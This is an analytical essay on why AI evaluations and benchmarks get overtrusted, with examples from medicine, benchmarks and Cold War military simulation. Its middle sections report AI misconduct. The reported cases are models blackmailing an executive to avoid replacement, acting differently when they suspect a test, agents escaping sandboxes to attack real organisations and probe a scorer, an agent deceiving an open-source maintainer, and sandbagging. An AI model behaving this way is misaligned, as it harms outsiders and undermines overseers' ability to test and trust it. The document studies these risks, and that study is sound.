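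In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%, because they were not clear enough to assess. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, and the nurses had to screen many patients a day. If the system rejected an image, the nurse was supposed to refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Some nurses were frustrated when they could see that a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. The system also needed an internet connection, and a two-hour outage at one clinic cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100.

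None of this lowers an accuracy score calculated on usable photographs. If the system reads 95% of the images it accepts correctly but rejects 21%, it gives a correct reading for only

0.79 × 0.95 ≈ 75%

of all images. The right figure for a clinic depends on what it does with the other 21%. Sending every such patient to a specialist is safe, but it defeats part of the purpose of screening locally.

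In a later study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's screening programme, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that the system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the images. The earlier tests had therefore fairly measured how well the system read photographs, but they had left out the lighting, the connection and the journey to the hospital, which determined how useful those readings were.

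### Systems that recognise a test

Even a perfect copy of the real setting would mislead an evaluator if the system behaved differently because it thought it was being tested. Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that claims about evaluation awareness need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring. These details matter because the published figures measure quite different things.

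In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5, and the human comparison group reached 0.92. This measures whether a model can tell the difference when asked, but a model working on a task may never consider the question.

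Another approach is to count how often a model says, without being asked, that it may be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated test of its behaviour, according to Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model in 2025. The model could have been aware of being tested more often than that, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

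If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are a less reliable guide to its behaviour in deployment. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of experiments at Anthropic. In one fictional scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learned that it would be replaced and found information it could use to blackmail the executive responsible. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

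Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate b_T when it takes its situation for a test and b_R when it takes it for real. If it takes a share t of cases for tests, its overall rate is

t × b_T + (1 − t) × b_R

With Opus 4's two rates, a model that recognised 90% of tests would misbehave in about 11% of test runs. If the same model mistook only 10% of real cases for tests, it would misbehave in about 50% of comparable real cases. The test score would be accurate in the sense that another thousand runs would give about 11% again. The gap comes entirely from the difference in t, the share of cases the model takes to be tests, and an ordinary error bar does not cover that difference.

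The researchers designed the scenario to put the model under pressure, so the 55.1% rate does not measure how often blackmail occurs in ordinary use. They also sorted the runs by what the model wrote rather than assigning its belief at random, so something else in a run, such as more careful reasoning, could have led it both to suspect a test and to refrain from blackmail. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 offers somewhat better evidence that the belief itself matters. When its researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, misbehaviour increased in some cases.

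Evaluation awareness has already limited what some tests can establish. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model often mentioned that it might be under evaluation, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

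More realistic tests are harder to recognise as tests, but realism is difficult to achieve. In 2026, AISI placed an agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research activities.

Leaving out parts of the real setting is a bigger problem for claims about how a system will behave than for claims about what it can do. If a model takes over a simulated network, it has the ability to do so, whatever it believed about the setting. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence, because it may depend on what the model believed. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue more generally that compliance under one kind of oversight may not carry over to settings with different tools, incentives or monitoring.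 They add that this does not make deployed models inherently deceptive.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. If it thinks it is attacking a fictional company, it may do things that it would refuse to do to a real one. In 2026, several models attacked real companies that they thought were fictional.

### Test environments that were not closed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks escaped their test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had assumed that the agents were cut off from the internet and from one another. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the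 evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI later paused part of its model training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The tests were supposed to be isolated and their targets fictional, but a misconfiguration had left a way out of the test environment. The incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the three models behaved differently once they saw evidence that their targets were real.

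Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. For about three months, its records listed no breach because nobody had looked for one. Anyone who took the lack of recorded breaches as proof that the tests were safely contained was making the closed-world assumption about the evaluators' own work.

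The review's results work out to about one breach in 47,000 runs, but that rate includes runs in properly sealed environments, where the models could not have reached anyone. Those runs provide little evidence of what the models would do if they had a way out. A meaningful rate would count only runs with outside access, and would need separate figures for different tasks and models.

AISI's own incident comes closer to providing such a rate. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts at two cyber ranges by seven models in July. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and to deceive the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found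 no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 attempts (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one, out of 35 (3%). However, the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI had also written some of the instructions incorrectly, which led the agents to believe the task had no solution within its intended limits. This explains only part of the behaviour, since agents acted the same way in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

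AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it stresses that nothing escaped from its sandbox. Its mistake was in what it assumed the agents would use that access for. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It has since begun to restrict internet access in its ranges and to require a specific reason for granting any. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

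An opening in the environment endangers outsiders and also makes the measurement less reliable. Kapoor and colleagues note that an agent with internet access may solve a task by looking up that specific task, in which case its success is weak evidence that it can solve others. Traces of earlier runs cause a similar problem. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that, in RAND's own tests, one model saved time and money by building on a different model's progress. Attempts that benefit from earlier ones are not independent, so the usual error bar is too narrow.

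### Why some tests have to stay isolated

Evaluators could respond by testing agents in the real world, but only where mistakes would do little harm. Kapoor and colleagues could do this with their iPhone app because little could go wrong beyond an unwanted submission to Apple. It would be irresponsible to test whether a model can take over a hospital's network by letting it try on a working hospital. The case for isolation gets stronger as the ability being tested gets more dangerous, so the evaluations with the highest stakes will often be the furthest from real conditions. The incidents of 2026 strengthen this argument, since the harm or risk to outsiders came from tests that were less isolated than they should have been, or than their designers thought.

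Evaluators can put some of the missing parts back without involving outsiders. RAND recommends adding active defenders to cyber tests, and AISI announced in April that it would work on ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Evaluators can also test on a staging copy, a duplicate of a working system that engineers use to try out changes. AISI spent two weeks using models to look for configuration errors in a staging version of its own research platform. The models found several real problems, including one that would have allowed an attacker to impersonate other users. Although such a test still leaves out most of the people, it includes the mistakes that accumulate in a real system, which the designers of a simulated network would have to think of and add.

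Simulation is also the safest way to study the behaviour that caused the incidents. In September, AISI tested how often models would attack outside parties' software supply chains without being asked to, this time with every target simulated. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the models suspected that the targets were fake, these rates could be higher or lower than with real ones.

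Developers therefore have to make some decisions without the evidence they would like. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's cyber abilities as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. No sandbox can fully establish whether a model can do this. When early tests of Astra gave strong results in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. A reader making the closed-world assumption would instead have concluded that the model was safe to release because it had not yet been shown to be that dangerous.

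## How a limited result comes to be overtrusted

An airline that knows its benchmark used patient customers and a copy of the booking system can keep enough staff on the refund desk in case those limits matter. If it cuts the desk as though the limits did not exist, it overtrusts the result. The idea comes from research on how people work with automated machines and needs some adjustment before it fits test scores.

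### Trust, reliance and capability

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished several ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a job without properly considering how well people will then perform.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) links misuse and disuse to trust, defined as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost part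 of their benefit.

Trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See call trust functionally specific if it matches the capability of each function rather than of the system as a whole. An airline's trust is not functionally specific if its agent passes 99% of tests on simple refunds and 84% on group bookings, but the airline trusts it equally with both.

The definition compares trust with what a system can do, which nobody knows when they read a score. Suppose the airline buys an agent after watching it pass five refund tasks, and the agent turns out to be excellent. The airline's trust didn't exceed the agent's capability, but the airline was lucky. For test results, it is more useful to compare reliance with the evidence available at the time. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly compare actual reliance with "independently warranted reliance".

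Trusting a system also differs from trusting a test result, and different people may do each. A hospital's buyers might overtrust the published accuracy of a sepsis alert and install it. If only 12% of its warnings turn out to be correct, as in Michigan, nurses might start to ignore it. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often occur because nobody considered how rare the condition is when setting the alarm's threshold.

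### A buyer who doubts the ranking

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because workload, lack of time and other pressures also affect what people do. For example, a manager choosing between two agents may have little trust in a public ranking but still rely on it entirely, buying the higher-ranked agent because she has nothing else to go on.

Whether this is overtrust depends on what she could have done instead. Suppose the ranking identifies the better agent 60% of the time, and the wrong choice costs the airline $50,000. The expected cost is $25,000 if she tosses a coin and $20,000 if she follows the ranking, so she is right to follow it, even though she will choose badly four times in ten. She would be overtrusting it if she also cut the refund desk, because she can't infer much about how many requests an agent will fail from knowing that it is the better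 one.

She may also be wrong that she has nothing better. A trial on the airline's own requests that picked the better agent 90% of the time would reduce the expected cost to $5,000, so it would be worth running if it cost less than $15,000.

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards, which are public rankings of AI models. They report that all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as rough aids. One interviewee described a ranking as "a prior to somehow limit my search space". Seven knew that developers can tune models to a fixed benchmark.

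The evidence for continued use is weaker than this summary suggests. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and one said they had never checked a ranking. The researchers counted only three people who used leaderboards to narrow down their options, and they listed six people, not eight, under "pragmatic skepticism". All eight were students or postdoctoral researchers recruited through one university department and personal contacts, and the results are self-reported.

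The interviews show two ways a ranking can influence people who don't trust it. All three specialists in language processing said that reviewers expect them to compare their work with the highest-scoring models. Seven of the eight interviewees chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations. If a colleague got the idea from a leaderboard, the score still affects the choice, but the person choosing never sees how the test worked. The study can't show how often this happens.

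### Broad names for narrow tests

Many people who hear about a score learn little about the test beyond its name. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, another for things found on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

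Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks of general "visual understanding" or "language understanding" wrongly present a limited collection as if it covered everything. Their examples include ImageNet, which one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, and GLUE, a set of language tasks whose name stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. They argue that designers of such benchmarks tend to assemble whatever tasks are easy to obtain, without a theory of the ability they want to measure.

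Earlier benchmarks had narrower aims. In the 1980s, researchers at IBM and DARPA developed a method in which competitors worked on the same task with the same data, and a referee scored the results. The tasks were practical, such as speech recognition, so people could check whether the test matched the job. Raji and colleagues say that this check doesn't work when the job is "understanding".

Their paper discusses two prominent examples and does not measure what readers concluded from the names. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence about the tests themselves by reviewing 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items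 from datasets that happened to be available.

Convenient test items can be unrepresentative in ways that aren't apparent from a benchmark's name. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. Someone who knows only that the model did well in "mathematics" has no reason to suspect this limitation.

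Even when a benchmark's creators state its limits carefully, reports of the results can omit them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes the creators of Humanity's Last Exam, who wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions". A headline that gives only the exam's name and a percentage leaves out that limit.

### Averages and missing error bars

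Leaderboards often combine several benchmarks into one number, which makes it harder to trust a model with some tasks and not others. Five of the eight researchers in the leaderboard interviews wanted separate results for different tasks.

Combining benchmarks also makes the evidence look stronger than it is if they share a flaw. Suppose a developer has tuned a model to multiple-choice questions, and six benchmarks all use that format. The model's six good scores are then not six independent reasons to expect good performance in use. If the errors of k benchmarks, as predictors of that performance, are equally large and have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them is only as informative as averaging

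k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

benchmarks with independent errors. For six benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 1.2. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but shared errors could explain the similar rankings that Desai and colleagues found among some benchmarks with the same format.

A score without an error bar also looks more exact than it is. Only 16% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed allowed for uncertainty when comparing results. Suppose a paper reports that one model scored 97% on 1,000 tasks and another scored 96%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

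√(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000 + 0.96 × 0.04 / 1,000) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

so chance could easily account for the one-point gap. (If both models attempted the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison would usually be more precise.) A reader who takes the gap at face value is treating an unreported error as no error. Small gaps are common among leading models: Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were bunched together.

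The 16% comes from Bean and colleagues' search of the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024, so it doesn't describe how developers report scores in 2026. It also depends on reviewers' judgement. For 46 papers that reviewers assessed twice, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, this would mean agreeing about 76% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.524). That average covers 30 questions, and error bars are probably easier to spot than most of the things reviewers had to assess. Even if the reviewers missed half of the papers that dealt with uncertainty, about two thirds of all the papers would still have ignored it.

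The review also found that 53.4% of papers presented some evidence of construct validity, but it counted even papers whose authors only suggested that their design better captured what users wanted.

### Who gains from a favourable score

Developers use benchmark scores in marketing, so they have a reason to publish flattering ones. Branford and Kraft discuss Llama 4, which Meta released in 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

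FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for its creation and reported a high score on it for the o3 model, but the funding stayed secret until o3's announcement. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The secrecy and the informal promise were good reasons to want an independent check of the score, but they don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

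A developer can exaggerate a model's performance without publishing a false number. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of one point. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be about 1.5 points above the versions' true level. If the developer publishes only that score, readers can't correct for the other nine. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a case that raises this concern. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested many private versions on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The version it submitted differed substantially from the one it released.

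A low score is sometimes the desirable one. A developer might prefer its model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that models can be programmed to underperform, a practice called sandbagging. The creators of a new benchmark may also welcome low scores, since a test that every model passes attracts less attention.

### Scores that become rules

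Institutions can rely on a score even if nobody in them has much faith in it. Governments have used test scores to choose which computers to buy for decades. By 1976, according to Raji and colleagues, the US government was assessing machines with standard sets of mock programs.

Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, list several roles for benchmarks in the EU's AI Act. They expect benchmarks to help show whether high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure enough, and to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. They also warn against "disproportionate trust" in such tests.

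A pass mark gives small differences in score large consequences. Suppose a rule requires 90% on a test of 1,000 tasks, and an agent's true success rate is 89%. The agent will pass by luck about one time in six. If its developer is allowed three attempts with fresh tasks, the chance of at least one pass rises to more than 40%. A customer who sees only a certificate marked "passed" could not tell this agent from one that always scores 99%.

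Using a score in a rule is not necessarily overtrust. Regulators need criteria that companies can predict, and a score that triggers a closer inspection does not need to be as accurate as one that replaces inspection. Branford and Kraft say that benchmarks remain in use partly because there is no better alternative. This puts institutions in a similar position to the manager with the doubtful ranking, and like her, they should check whether they could afford a better test for the decision.

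Experience after adoption may not correct a mistaken impression. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is warranted. Repeated satisfactory use increases reliance, while severe failures may be too rare to reduce it. For example, if an agent makes a disastrous error once in 5,000 requests, an employee has an 82% chance of seeing none in the first 1,000. Their account is conceptual and does not estimate how common the problem is.

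### What developers expected and what researchers measured

A randomised trial at METR gives direct evidence that people can misjudge an AI system even after using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

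The developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

Their prediction was not unreasonable. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, had run a randomised trial with 96 Google engineers on one complex task and estimated that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. They warned that the effect might not carry over to other tools or later dates. It may also not apply to developers who already know a project well.

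METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither interval rules out no effect.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. For example, if developers withheld one task in five and AI would have halved the time on those tasks, a 4% time saving on the rest would mean an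 overall saving of about 13% (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%), assuming all tasks were equally long.

The developers' predictions seem to have contained some useful information. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a time saving of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

In the first trial, developers overtrusted a system. The researchers did not vary which benchmark scores the developers had seen, so the trial didn't test whether the scores had caused this. Few studies have measured how people's beliefs change after they see a score. Sadeghi and colleagues call for research that tracks how exposure to leaderboards affects which models people choose.

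Researchers could test the effect on beliefs by randomly dividing buyers into three groups. The first would see an agent's score, the second would see the score with its error bar and test conditions, and the third would see no score. Each buyer would predict the agent's success rate on a set of real requests, and the researchers would then run the agent on those requests. Each group's average prediction minus the actual rate would show how much the group overestimated the agent, and comparing the groups would show how much of that came from the score and its presentation. Without such studies, the mechanisms described above are plausible explanations of overtrust, but nobody can say how much each contributes.

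### When people trust too little

People also underestimate AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) describes a survey about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best accuracy would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. It had found similar underestimates on three earlier benchmarks, including MMLU.

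These experts underestimated future scores, which is different from underestimating what models can do in use. The same person could expect scores to rise too slowly and still read too much into each new score. Not all forecasters underestimate scores. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue growth. Revenue reflects actual use more closely than benchmark scores do, although customers also pay for products that disappoint them.

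Scores can understate ability, as GPT-6 Astra's did on the harness that kept only its notes. An experiment can also lead readers to underestimate AI. METR's first trial found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers by 19% on projects they knew well. Anyone who cites that figure as the effect of AI on programming in general is making the closed-world assumption. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before.

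Some estimates for 2026 are much higher, but they depend on strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

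How much weight a result deserves also depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose the evidence suggests a 10% chance that a model can break into a company's network. Preparing for such an attack costs $1 million, and being unprepared for a capable model would cost $20 million. The company should prepare, because the expected loss of $2 million exceeds the cost of preparing. But the company would be overtrusting the model if it relied on it to find the weaknesses in its network, since there is a 90% chance that the model is not good enough.

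## Military models and simulations that could not be checked against war

Armed forces have used simulations to plan for wars they hope never to fight, and they can't start a war to check the results. People inside and outside the military have argued for decades about how much these unchecked results are worth. The historian Paul Edwards approached the subject through politics and culture in *The Closed World* (1996), while analysts at RAND approached it through the models they built and used.

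### Edwards's closed world

Edwards uses "closed-world discourse" to mean the language, technologies and practices that supported an American Cold War vision of central, automated control over the globe. His opening chapter, *We Defend Every Place*, traces the vision to the policy of containing communism that President Truman announced in 1947. Under this policy, every local conflict became part of one struggle between the superpowers. Computers made central command practical on that scale and encouraged officials to see world politics as a system that experts could manage.

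Nuclear weapons made simulation especially important. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb too, neither side could use its weapons without risking its own destruction, and nobody had experience of a war between two nuclear powers. Planners had to rely on war games, calculations and hypothetical rules of engagement, with no real outcomes that could show a scenario was wrong. Edwards argues that these simulations came to matter more politically than the unusable weapons, because each side wanted a winning scenario more than it wanted to fight.

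Edwards took the term "closed world" from the critic Sherman Hawkins, who applied it to Shakespeare plays confined to a place such as a castle or a walled city. Its opposite is the "green world" of forests and magic, as in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, rather than an open world. Reiter's closed-world assumption is a rule of inference, whereas Edwards's closed world is a way of seeing and organising things, which may be dangerous or deluded but can't be logically valid or invalid.

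The two meanings are closest in the "microworlds" of early AI, which Edwards connects with Cold War politics in *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*. A microworld is a small simulated domain, such as a table with a few coloured blocks. Because the programmer created every block, a program can safely conclude that an unlisted block does not exist. An officer cannot safely rule out an aircraft just because it is missing from a computer's map of the sky.

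### SAGE and Igloo White

For Edwards, the typical closed-world space was a control room of SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the air-defence system that the United States built after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. *Eindämmung*, his later essay in German, describes how it worked. Radar stations sent coded data to a windowless concrete building, where a 270-ton computer combined them with flight plans and weather reports. The computer tracked all aircraft in its sector and displayed them on a schematic map. Operators decided what to do about unknown aircraft. The computer then calculated an interception course and sent it to a fighter, which could fly most of the way on its own. All 23 sectors were working by 1961, and the system cost between $5 billion and $12 billion in total.

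An Air Force film excerpted in *SAGE Talk Transcript* shows an interception that ends with the enemy destroyed, and calls SAGE "the finest possible air defense" against manned bombers. Edwards writes that SAGE never worked especially well and was easy to disrupt, but that the Air Force still used it as a template for at least 25 other command systems. The standard for success was extremely high, because if the defence shot down 90 of 100 bombers carrying nuclear weapons, the other ten could still destroy their targets.

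Others rate American air defence more highly. In *Searching the Skies*, a history written for the Air Force, Winkler (1997) counts the ability to defend against bombers as a real American advantage in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But no bombers came, so the crisis did not show how many the defences would have stopped.

Jon Guice, in *Selected Bibliography* (Westwick, 1997), welcomed Edwards's book as a counterpoint to histories of computing that look only at the technology's internal development. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, criticises the literature on SAGE for tending to present digital computing as a rational response to the threat of Soviet bombers. The title alludes to a theory of organisations in which people with a favourite solution look for a problem to attach it to.

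This objection applies only partly to Edwards's account. SAGE's computer came from Whirlwind, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that began as a flight simulator and became too expensive for its naval sponsor. Its director, Jay Forrester, looked for a more urgent military purpose, and air defence saved the project. But if the search for funding explains so much of this history, a shared vision of global control may explain less of it than Edwards suggests.

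Igloo White, an American bombing operation from 1967 to 1972, is a clearer example of people trusting what a screen showed. The Air Force scattered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos, which North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. When the sensors picked up engine noise, body heat or the smell of urine, a computer in Thailand displayed a moving white "worm" on a map. Aircraft bombed the area shown, and the worm disappeared.

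Officials claimed that the operation had destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. In 1971, a Senate subcommittee found that the previous year's claims greatly exceeded the US embassy's estimate of the number of trucks in all of North Vietnam. The guerrillas had learned to trigger the sensors with taped engine noise and bags of urine. Reconnaissance flights rarely found wrecks, and officials said this was because the enemy dragged them away at night.

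A worm on the screen could disappear because bombs had hit a truck or because they had hit a tape recorder. Anyone who concluded from the empty screen that the trucks were gone was making Reiter's closed-world assumption while also taking part in Edwards's closed world. In 1972, North Vietnam mounted a major offensive in the south with tanks and artillery.

### Lanchester's square law

A simulated ground war needs a rule for how fast each side loses soldiers. Many simulations have used equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. Let A and B be the numbers still fighting on each side, and let a and b be their effectiveness, the rate at which one soldier puts enemies out of action:

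dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting and how well they shoot. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives aA dA = bB dB, which integrates to

aA² − bB² = constant

This is the square law. If 1,000 soldiers fight 800 equally effective ones to the end, the constant is 1,000² − 800² = 360,000, and the larger side wins with √360,000 = 600 survivors. If each soldier on the smaller side is twice as effective, the constant is 1,000² − 2 × 800² = −280,000, and the smaller side wins with √(280,000/2), or about 374 survivors.

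Training, terrain, morale and surprise affect the result only through the ratio b/a, which stays fixed throughout the battle. The result is very sensitive to this ratio:

| Effectiveness of the smaller side relative to the larger | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Larger side | 600 |
| 1.5 | Larger side | 200 |
| 1.6 | Smaller side | 122 |
| 2.0 | Smaller side | 374 |

The winner changes at a ratio of (1,000/800)², or about 1.56. To predict the winner of a battle near that ratio, an analyst would have to know to within a few per cent how the two armies compare in training, morale and everything else.

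A single fixed effectiveness ratio also represents some advantages badly. Surprise helps most at the start, but a model with a constant ratio has to treat it as if it lasted the whole battle. If a force of 800 ambushes a force of 1,000 and removes 250 soldiers before anyone can fire back, 800 soldiers then face 750. If both sides are equally effective from then on, the ambushers win with about 278 survivors.

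The modeler also chooses the equations. The square law assumes that everyone can fire at any enemy and moves on to a new target when one falls. Lanchester's linear law suits a series of single combats. It holds aA − bB constant, so if both sides are equally effective, a force of 1,000 that wipes out a force of 800 has 200 survivors, compared with 600 under the square law.

Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, write that the outcomes of historical battles have borne no relationship to the raw ratio of forces. The data make sense once analysts adjust each side's strength for terrain, preparation, training and organisation. But some of those values may be unknown before a battle, so models that rely on them can describe past battles better than they predict future ones.

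This also makes it hard to prove a model wrong. Suppose 800 soldiers beat 1,000, and 374 of them survive. An analyst can explain the result by saying that the 800 were twice as effective, and the equations will fit exactly. If 278 had survived, a different ratio would have fit just as well. The analyst can test the model only by fixing the ratio beforehand or by using the ratio from one battle to predict another.

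### The base of sand

Paul Davis of RAND and Donald Blumenthal, a consultant to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wrote a paper that grew out of a December 1989 workshop with people who had built and used military models. They concluded that the US Defense Department's approach to combat models was "fatally flawed" because the department gave a great deal of attention to faster computers, better displays and linked war games, but far too little to whether the models were right. They wrote that in many cases the models rested on "a base of sand".

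In several of their examples, officers learned false lessons from war games. Some games divided the map into hexagons and gave each the average terrain of its region, so officers learned that they could not cross ground that real troops could cross. In other games, officers learned that an attack fails without a large advantage in numbers, because the models gave too little weight to surprise, speed and attacks from the side. Major exercises also limited Soviet units to speeds that Western officers found plausible, although Soviet doctrine aimed for faster attacks.

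Military organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. This agreement did not show that either model was right. In 1989, when NATO wanted to know the smallest force that could hold its front, estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions. The analysts who presented them did not at first mention the uncertainty or the disagreement.

Davis and Blumenthal saw these causes:

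- **No vigorous military science.** The department spent little on historical or experimental research into how combat works, and it treated models as tools for particular jobs instead of theories to test and improve.
- **Divided communities.** Planners, historians and modellers rarely compared their work, nor did the different services.
- **Poor methods and standards.** Modellers lacked good theories and practices for building and evaluating models.
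- **Computer problems.** Software was often poor, and one organisation's models might not work with another's.

Nobody was responsible for fixing these problems. Davis and Blumenthal proposed an Office of Military Science that would leave most research to others but pay for historical research, comparisons between models, journals and textbooks. They did not want it to certify models centrally, which they thought would lead to "bureaucratic mischief". They also wanted the department to distinguish research models, which express what people know about combat, from simpler application models for particular decisions.

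Their evidence is limited because they chose examples from their own experience and didn't survey the models in use, so they could not say what share were bad. They acknowledged leaving out many successes. RAND was also among the organisations that might receive more research money under their plan. But they were criticising their own profession, and sometimes their colleagues' methods.

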